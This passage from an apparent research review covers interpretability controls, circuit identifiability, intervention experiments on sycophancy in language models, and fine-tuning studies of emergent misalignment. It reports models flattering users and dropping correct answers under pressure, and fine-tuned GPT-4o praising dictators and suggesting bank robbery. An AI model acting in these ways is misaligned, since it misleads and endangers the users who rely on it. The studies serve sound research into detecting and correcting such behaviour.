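Two earlier experiments found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In 2023 Bricken and others reported that similar scores separated the two when the networks had only one layer. In 2024 Karvonen and others found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smaller models. They suggest that language differs from chess because many concepts have their own rare words, so even a random network keeps them somewhat separate. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking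 two pieces at once, need not be rare.

Heap and colleagues also found that the trained models differed from random networks in the range of words their features responded to. Features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, even in late layers. In the trained models, later features responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore argue only that a high average score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. A team with a "deference feature" should at least check that it responds to deference in many wordings.

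Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Each feature in an autoencoder has a rule for when it becomes active and a direction that it adds to the rebuilt activations when it is. In some versions, the researchers fixed either the rules or the directions at random values. In another, the directions started at random values and could change only slightly. The partly random autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones on the standard tests.

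| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The part that wasn't fixed could still learn from a trained language model, so these autoencoders may have picked up real information. The scores still show that an autoencoder can pass the standard tests without finding the directions the model uses.

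To check that directly, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four leading types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still accounted for about 67% of the variation, which most researchers would have taken as a fairly good result.

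Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see a general problem behind the results for saliency maps and autoencoders. A structure that researchers find in a network's activations may come from the input data, from how the model processes it, or from the researchers' own minds. Random networks help identify structure that comes from the data, because they receive the same data as the network being studied.

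### How many explanations fit one small network

Even when a network has learned a task, researchers may find several incompatible explanations of how it does it, each of which passes their tests. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if the evidence singles it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

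They trained one network to compute XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two middle layers of three neurons each. It could compute the rule in different ways, including these two:

- Check whether at least one input is 1, check whether they are not both 1, and output 1 if both checks succeed.
- Check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

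The researchers first searched for circuits by testing every possible set of neurons and connections with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they then went through the neurons layer by layer and listed the simple logical operations (such as AND and OR) that matched each neuron's activations. A circuit had about 536 complete interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

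They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with the two methods above and looking for neurons that could be carrying out the intermediate checks. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from one input into another and saw whether the output changed as the method predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each method. So a team that had thought of only one method could have tested it by intervention, got a perfect score, and never learned that the other did just as well.

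The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the middle layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had only one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same method in different neurons, and many of the 85 circuits must share most of their parts. Networks also often contain backup pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour, so several circuits could all be correct. The finding that two different methods both passed the intervention test is harder to dismiss.

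It's also unclear how far the results apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. One possible reason is that a language model uses the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, which may rule out many explanations that a tiny single-purpose network allows. In one of their own experiments, the number of explanations fell when they trained a network on several logical rules at once, at least up to four rules.

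### Matching almost any algorithm to almost any network

In the second search, the researchers needed a mapping, a rule that translates a network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. The mapping for a deference direction is very simple. It multiplies each activation by the matching entry in the direction and sums the results. Denis Sutter and others showed in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match almost any algorithm to almost any network, even a random one, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

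A complicated enough mapping can make a model appear to carry out an algorithm that the mapping itself carries out. This can happen because the model's activations usually still contain the original input in scrambled form, so the mapping can unscramble the input and run the algorithm on it.

One solution is to allow only simple mappings, such as directions, but the result then depends on the assumption that the network represents things that simply, which is only roughly true at best. A team can at least say in advance which mappings it will allow, and try the same mappings on a rival explanation and on a random network. If those match equally well, the original match isn't evidence for the explanation.

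### Whether there has to be a single right explanation

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. One view is that it doesn't, as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists can describe the motion of a pendulum with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but give the same predictions, and few physicists worry about which is right.

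Researchers who want a unique explanation need stricter standards. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't leave only one in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They prefer to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

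*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the right kind of explanation depends on what people want to know, so researchers should state their questions, the forms of explanation they will accept, and how they will measure errors. Once those are set, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them. Someone who thinks that a network runs one true algorithm should want this too, because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

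This seems right, but it gives less freedom to anyone making a unifying claim. A developer might not care which neurons carry out deference, but whether one mechanism or six produce the six behaviours affects what the developer should expect after correcting one of them. If the evidence fits both explanations equally well, the developer doesn't yet know whether a single fix will work.

### The information bottleneck

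As another control, researchers can remove the proposed cause and check whether the effect remains. This kind of test cast doubt on a famous unifying claim about deep learning.

Deep networks often do well on examples they have never seen, even when they have enough adjustable numbers to memorise their training data. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby offered an explanation based on the information bottleneck, an idea that Tishby had developed with others in the 1990s. If $X$ is the input, $Y$ the correct answer and $T$ the activations of a layer, a good layer should make

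$$I(X;T)-\beta\, I(T;Y)$$

as small as possible. Here $I$ is the information that two things carry about each other, and $\beta$ sets how much the answer matters compared with brevity. The layer should keep what helps with the answer and forget the rest of the input.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks and saw the layers first gain information about the answer, then slowly lose information about the input. They called the second phase compression, attributed it to randomness in the training process, and argued that it explains why deep networks generalise. Compression also seemed to explain why extra layers help.

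Andrew Saxe and others tested these links in 2018. Most of the original networks used the tanh activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into an output that levels off at −1 and 1. Saxe's group switched to ReLU, a more common function with no upper limit. The compression phase mostly disappeared, but the networks still generalised. They also saw compression in networks that generalised badly and in networks trained without randomness.

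They traced much of the compression to the way people had measured it. To estimate information, researchers sorted each neuron's outputs into bins. If eight equally common inputs produce outputs in eight different bins, the output carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information about the input. As training makes the weights larger, tanh pushes the outputs towards its two limits. Once four outputs are in the lowest bin and four in the highest, the measured information falls to $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. ReLU has no upper limit where outputs can pile up.

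Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe's group had measured information badly in the ReLU networks. Other researchers found compression in some of those networks using different estimators. In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and others pointed out that in a network with no internal randomness, the true value of $I(X;T)$ is usually either constant or infinite. They concluded that the published curves actually showed how tightly the activations clustered.

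Clustering may well be useful for understanding how networks learn, but the original claim that compression causes generalisation has not regained support. If compression appears with one estimator and vanishes with another, supporters of the claim need a reason independent of the theory to trust the first estimator. The deference team would have a similar problem if its direction appeared with only one method of extracting features.

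### Whether single neurons make sense after all

Controls can also encourage a field to give up on something too early. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and others, which found that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Findings like this, together with the superposition hypothesis, convinced many researchers that neurons were too tangled to study directly. In autumn 2026, several groups questioned this view.

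In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examines the circuit that introduced superposition to much of the field. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature in a vision model that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

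Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons whose new uses developed from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A clever person can connect almost any two things by a chain of reasonable steps, so that explanation needs a control, however attractive it is. A good control would be to give the same analysts random sets of inputs and count how often they find a chain. Another good test is to watch the neuron during training. If the explanation is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports seeing this kind of growth wherever he has looked. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the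 90% figure depends on where people set the thresholds.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy comparison, and features from random networks can do well on similar tests. More impressively, the descriptions helped the researchers write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion word fragments. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons serve unrelated functions.

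*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

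A neuron that people find easy to understand may still be unimportant to the model. Biderman and colleagues describe how neurons that respond to only one type of image once seemed a promising way to understand vision models. Researchers later found in experiments that such neurons harmed the models' performance and were left over from early training. The new studies partly avoid this problem by switching neurons off or measuring their contribution.

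The 92.2% result may also depend on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that it comes from one model and repeated the test on 23 others. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each word fragment rose, and was about 20 times higher in the largest Gemma 3 model than in the smallest. These results measure how many neurons a model needs, so they don't contradict the finding that most neurons have one main job. However, a complete explanation of a large model's behaviour could still involve a very large number of neurons.

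If single neurons turn out to be readable, the deference team could also check its claim by listing the neurons that contribute most to its direction in each of the six situations. If the six lists had little in common, several mechanisms might be contributing to one direction, and the team would have to look further before saying that a single mechanism explains all six findings.

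## Intervention experiments on whether behaviours share one mechanism

Controls can show that the deference direction is more than an artefact, but not that it affects all six behaviours. Researchers have run intervention experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, with differing results. One study reports a mechanism that twelve models share. Others split sycophancy into two or three parts, and a study of two small models found no usable direction.

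### What removing, adding and swapping can show

Removing a part of a model tests whether a behaviour depends on it, and adding or swapping one tests whether it can change the behaviour. If one of these interventions affects both flattery and giving in to pressure, the two may share a mechanism, but there are other explanations. For example, both may need the same general-purpose part but otherwise work differently, just as a radio and a toaster on one fuse both stop when it blows.

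An intervention can change two behaviours because both pass through the same output stage. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They replaced each attention head's output with its output on the same question without the user's opinion. For some heads in later layers, this restored the correct answer. The same heads also mattered when the user gave no opinion and the researchers swapped the letters attached to two answers. These heads seem to pass on whichever answer the model has already selected, so disabling them would affect both honest and sycophantic answers. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Removing a few of these made the model much less sycophantic and barely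 reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions.

Side effects can also come from the way researchers compute a direction. Suppose a model represents agreement and praise with two unrelated directions, $a$ and $p$, each of length 1. A team that mixes both behaviours in its examples might get

$$v=\frac{a+p}{\sqrt2}.$$

Adding an amount $\alpha$ of $v$ then adds about $0.71\alpha$ of each. Both behaviours increase, although the model handles them separately.

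An intervention can also mislead by damaging the model generally. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steered several layers of Llama 3.2 at once to make it keep its correct answers when someone objected. Steering four layers lowered accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5% even on first answers, before any objection. The model sometimes produced text like "Einstein, but Einstein...". A chatbot in that state would also flatter people less, and a careless team could mistake this for success.

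*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in experiments that disable parts of a model to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Experts judged that earlier methods produced scrambled text rather than aphasia. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to tell the two apart and used it to choose which attention heads to disable. Their method produced the intended kind of aphasia in 38 of 42 settings, compared with 10 for the best method that searched without the classifier.

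Compensation can lead to the opposite mistake, making two behaviours that share a mechanism look separate. If only one of them has a backup, removing the mechanism will change only the behaviour without a backup.

Finally, steering may work through parts that the model doesn't normally rely on. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) steered a Qwen model that had been instructed to be sycophantic, lowering its sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. Nearly all of the steering effect travelled through 2,998 connections between components, but reproducing most of the sycophancy caused by the instructions took almost 100,000. They also swapped in activations from a run with the opposite instructions. Swapping only the part along their sycophancy direction removed about 30% of the model's preference for sycophantic answers, while swapping the layer's whole state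 removed 81%. The direction is therefore a good way to control sycophancy in this model, but it explains less than a third of the preference for sycophantic answers.

### Testing every intervention against every behaviour

A better experiment tests every intervention against every behaviour. It also includes a random intervention and some ordinary ability that ought to stay the same. Here is an invented example for two of the deferential behaviours, with changes in percentage points:

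| Intervention | Abandons correct answers | Praises weak essays | Errors on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove direction A | −30 | −2 | 0 |
| Remove direction B | −1 | −25 | +1 |
| Remove a random direction | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove a whole layer | −40 | −35 | +45 |

Removing the layer reveals very little, because the chatbot can no longer answer ordinary questions either. Directions A and B are more informative, because each affects a different behaviour and has almost no effect on the other. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area of the brain impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech.

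The result for direction A would not be enough by itself. Suppose both behaviours depend on one mechanism, but the chatbot abandons answers only when the mechanism is above 80% of full strength and praises weak essays whenever it is above 20%. Halving the mechanism's full strength would stop the chatbot from abandoning answers but not from praising weak essays.

A proof in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* shows what the result for direction B adds. Let $C$ be how often the chatbot abandons answers and $D$ how often it praises weak essays. Suppose that one process of strength $p$ drives both, so that

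$$C=f(p),\qquad D=g(p),$$

and neither rate falls when $p$ rises. $C$ is lower after removing A than after removing B, so $p$ must be lower after removing A. But $D$ is higher after removing A, so $p$ must also be higher. That is a contradiction, and no single process of this kind can produce the table.

This doesn't prove that the chatbot contains two separate modules. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduced a double dissociation between memory tasks in a model with no dedicated verbal or spatial module. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that networks that spread their functions across many units can also produce double dissociations. In the aphasia experiments, the sets of heads that produced different types of aphasia overlapped considerably. So two behaviours can share many parts even if they don't both rise and fall with one quantity.

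Showing that two behaviours do share a mechanism is harder. The team needs an intervention that changes both and spares ordinary abilities. It also has to try seriously to change one behaviour without the other, and find that it can't. Testing only one intervention isn't enough, because a different one might change just one of the behaviours.

### Shared heads for sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studies sycophancy in twelve open models from five laboratories, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It argues that when a model agrees with a user's mistake, it still detects the mistake, using the same attention heads that it uses to recognise any false statement.

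To find those heads, Pandey gave each model prompts in which a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" A second set of prompts asked whether a statement was true or false. For each set, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between the right and wrong versions. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings, while about one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

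Attention heads often serve several tasks, so some overlap is normal. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell to 5 of 15. This control suggests that many of the shared heads are related to correctness.

Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. The result is strong evidence that the heads affect sycophancy, but weaker evidence that sycophancy and fact-checking share a mechanism, because silencing the supposedly shared heads changed only one of them. Other parts of the model might take over fact-checking when the heads are silenced, but the experiment doesn't show that. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same, at 50%, which is what guessing would score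 on a balanced true-or-false test.

The heads have different effects in different models. Silencing them made Gemma-2-2B much more sycophantic but reduced Qwen3-8B's sycophancy by 61 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of 57 shared heads with their averages changed sycophancy by only 3.5 points, which could easily be chance. Pandey attributes this small change to backup pathways in large models. That is plausible, especially since removing the sycophancy direction from the same model did have an effect. But backup pathways could explain almost any failed ablation, so this explanation needs its own test, such as disabling the suspected backups as well.

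Pandey also checked the ranking by swapping activations one head at a time, which measures each head's effect more directly. The overlap was still 10 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Judging whether a statement is true is also different from lying. When Pandey told models to lie, the overlap with the sycophancy heads was 6 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B, and ranged from 25% to 74% across seven models. Chen and colleagues object that the sycophancy heads probably track truth and not the user's opinion, because the study found them by comparing users' correct and incorrect opinions. This seems right, since if both sets of prompts differ in whether a claim is true, we should expect to find heads that respond to truth in both.

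Many of the same heads respond to a false claim whether it appears on its own or comes from a user who wants agreement. Training that makes a model less sycophantic may leave this response in place. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time and its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

Pandey got a different result for opinions, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", where there was no fact to get wrong. Agreeing with them used many of the same heads, but the heads wrote in a different direction. The cosine between the opinion direction and the direction for factual correctness was below 0.14 in absolute value in every model tested, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Silencing the heads that all three tasks shared had small effects on agreement with opinions, raising it in some models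 and lowering it in others. So even in the study that makes the strongest case for a shared mechanism, agreeing about facts and agreeing about opinions look at least partly separate.

### Separating agreement from praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, come closest to the full table of interventions and behaviours. They studied three behaviours:

- sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a user's false claim although it knows the right answer
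- genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true
- sycophantic praise, such as telling the user "You are brilliant"

For each behaviour, they separately averaged the activations from examples with the behaviour and examples without it, and used the difference between the two averages as the behaviour's direction. They then steered the model with each direction in turn and measured all three behaviours. The figures below are changes in percentage points, averaged across the model's layers.

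| Model | Direction used | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Sycophantic agreement and praise show a convincing double dissociation. Steering towards either one barely affected the other, even though both were rare at the start and so had room to increase.

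The case for separating sycophantic from genuine agreement is weaker than the table suggests. The unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. If the model had just one mechanism for agreeing with users, strengthening it would make the model accept false claims but couldn't raise its agreement with true ones, which was already at the maximum. Weakening it would make the model reject true claims but could barely lower its agreement with false ones, which was already near zero. One mechanism could therefore produce the same pattern, and the proof about double dissociations doesn't apply.

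A repeat of the experiment used harder questions, on which the unsteered model agreed with false claims about half the time. Steering with the sycophantic agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. The corresponding ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. These effects are less clear-cut, but they are useful evidence because the behaviours had more room to change together.

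In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement have a cosine of about 0.99, so there seems to be one general signal for agreement at that depth. By layer 25 the cosine is about 0.07, so whether a team reports one direction or two depends on which layers it examines.

### When the answer depends on the model

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether giving in to a user on facts differs from giving in on opinions. In their conversations, a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant disagreed, and the user insisted with a phrase like "No, that's not right." The researchers computed one direction from the factual conversations and another from the opinion conversations, and used each to steer both behaviours. The table shows the largest change in the rate of sycophancy,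 in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour | Steering with its own direction | Steering with the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Giving in on facts | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Giving in on opinions | 80 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Giving in on facts | 22 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Giving in on opinions | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma the two directions are almost interchangeable, with a cosine of 0.84. In Llama the cosine is −0.11 and each behaviour responds best to its own direction, but the separation is only partial because each direction also affects the other behaviour. Even so, using the two directions separately in Llama reduced sycophancy to 9% on facts and 7% on opinions without spoiling too many replies, compared with 11% and 14% for one combined direction.

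These directions may partly capture the wording of the reply. Baez and colleagues read the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had written something like "You're right to push back." As a control, they trained a classifier on the text of the replies alone. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random sycophantic reply scores higher than a random non-sycophantic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For facts in Gemma, the text classifier scored 0.97 and the probe on activations 0.98. Steering changed the model's behaviour, so the directions capture more than wording, but the probe results alone are weak evidence of how the model decides to give in.

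Which heads matter also depends on how the user applies pressure. Chen and colleagues found that 8 of the 10 most important early heads in Llama-3.1-8B stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming it. Only 4 of the 10 stayed the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. Several of the new heads encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. Abandoning an answer and adopting the user's answer therefore seem to depend on partly different components, even though they may look like one behaviour in a transcript.

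### A protocol that two small models failed

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts, before a model starts its reply, whether it will give in. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged each answer in four ways: with plain doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a report that everyone else disagreed. The models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of conversations.

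The researchers decided in advance how a direction would have to perform before they would intervene on it. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Use only half of the questions to find the direction, and save the other half for testing what it causes.
2. For each question, compare conversations in which the model gave in with those in which it held firm, and average these differences across questions. This stops the direction from simply learning which topics are difficult.
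3. Leave out one whole question at a time, compute the direction from the rest, and score the conversations about the missing question. Conversations about the same question are nearly identical, so leaving out just one of them would be too easy a test.
4. Shuffle the labels within each question and repeat the analysis 20 times, as a null control.
5. Run the same method on a difference that certainly exists, in this case whether the prompt contains a challenge from the user.
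6. Go on to intervention only if the direction scores at least 0.70 and also beats the average shuffled score by two standard deviations.

Without these steps, the direction would have looked good. In a pilot with 52 conversations, it scored 0.81 on the same conversations used to compute it. But each list of activations contained 1,536 numbers, enough to separate almost any 52 conversations under any labelling. When the researchers computed the direction with whole questions left out and tested it on those questions, the score dropped to 0.53.

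With more data, the best scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. Qwen's was barely above the threshold set using shuffled labels, and Llama's was below it. The check on whether the user had challenged the model scored a perfect 1.00 in both. Both models therefore failed the test for a direction that predicts giving in, and Aamir and Bin Adil didn't run the intervention.

The protocol is good, but the result is narrow. Detecting whether a prompt contains an extra message is very easy, so the perfect score doesn't show that the method would find a subtle signal. The models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers read only one position in the text. They acknowledge that attention heads, larger models or combinations of directions might give a different result. For example, Genadi and colleagues found that steering selected attention heads in Gemma-3-4B raised accuracy after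 an objection from 42.6% to 53.6%, while random directions in attention heads left it at 42.7%.

In the same study, the researchers had a plausible explanation for a pattern that disappeared with more data. In the pilot, the Qwen model dropped a correct answer without giving another in five cases, all after the user said that everyone else disagreed and asked the model to double-check. The researchers' explanation was that a model which can't check anything might reply that it can't verify the answer. The pattern was statistically significant in the pilot, but with four times as much data, the cases were spread across three of the four kinds of challenge.

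### Whether the studies conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Pandey counts attention heads, while Vennemeyer and colleagues count directions, and one head can write to several directions. Agreeing with users can therefore involve many shared heads even if the model represents different kinds of agreement separately. The studies also cover different behaviours. Pandey didn't test praise, so the shared heads aren't evidence that one mechanism produces both agreement and praise.

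Timing explains some of the rest. Baez and colleagues read activations after the model had given in, while Aamir and Bin Adil read them just before it replied. A model could easily have a clear representation of giving in once it has done so, without having a clear signal beforehand.

Llama-3.1-8B is the most useful test case because four of the studies used it. In that model, praise and agreement respond to different directions, giving in on facts is partly separate from giving in on opinions, and giving in to "Are you sure?" depends on different heads from giving in to a stated opinion. In the head-by-head swaps, sycophancy and fact-checking shared only 3 of 15 heads. These results count strongly against one mechanism for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma models look more unified, at least for giving in on facts and opinions.

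Some findings still conflict. Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and directions for truthfulness, and took this as a sign that the mechanisms are related but distinct. Pandey attributes the limited overlap to differences in the format of their prompts. Pandey also found almost no similarity between the directions for opinions and facts in the models tested, whereas Baez and colleagues found them nearly identical in Gemma-3-12B. The studies used different models, prompts and reading positions, so nobody can yet say which difference is responsible.

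Similarly, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in 2024, but later studies cited by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found several directions.

Making a chatbot less likely to accept false claims may not stop it from flattering people. To find out how much correcting one behaviour changes the others, researchers could run all of these interventions on the same model with the same prompts, and measure agreement on facts, agreement on opinions, praise and ordinary accuracy each time. They would also need to intervene at several depths in the model.

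## Fine-tuning experiments and the persona account of AI assistants

Steering changes a model only while it is applied. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes the model itself, and its effects can spread surprisingly far beyond the subject of those examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

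How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley's group got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Most of the misalignment disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't explain the effect.

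In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect without code by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and several other subjects. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

### The persona selection model

One explanation is that the model has started to play a different character. The best-known version of this idea is in *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people and characters, so it learns to simulate them. The paper calls these simulated characters personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character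 users mostly deal with.

On this account, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If $c$ is a possible character and the example pairs a request $x$ with a reply $y$, then

$$P(c \mid x,y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x,c).$$

According to the persona account, training a model on a reply makes characters who would probably give that reply more likely. Someone who slips a security hole into a customer's program may well be malicious, so training on such replies makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the customer asked for the hole, adding it is hardly evidence of malice.

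Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain a wide range of findings:

- Emergent misalignment appears after training on insecure code, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code.
- A model trained to use outdated bird names also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the United States 38 states.
- A model trained on documents about an assistant called Pangolin that replies in German did so when told to act as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin's replies.
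- Assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. A Claude model that was running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.
- When researchers started a sentence about Claude's secret goal, Claude finished it with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.
- A feature that is active when characters in stories face a moral dilemma is also active when Claude faces one.

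This is a unifying claim, but it is looser than the claim about a deference direction because it describes how training changes a model without specifying which components account for the change.

### What changed inside GPT-4o

The best-known internal evidence comes from the study by Wang and colleagues, which appeared in June 2025 and then at the ICLR conference in 2026. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning in four steps:

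1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for ordinary pretraining text.
2. They put 44 test questions to the model before and after it learned to give bad advice, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of its replies incoherent.
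4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most strongly.

The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code, but was less effective after training on bad legal advice.

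The rise in this one feature also separated every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one. That is less impressive for the nine misaligned models whose activations they had used to rank the features. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a better test because the ranking did not use them.

Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code. Training on a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%.

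In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and features for safety and for being an assistant became less active.

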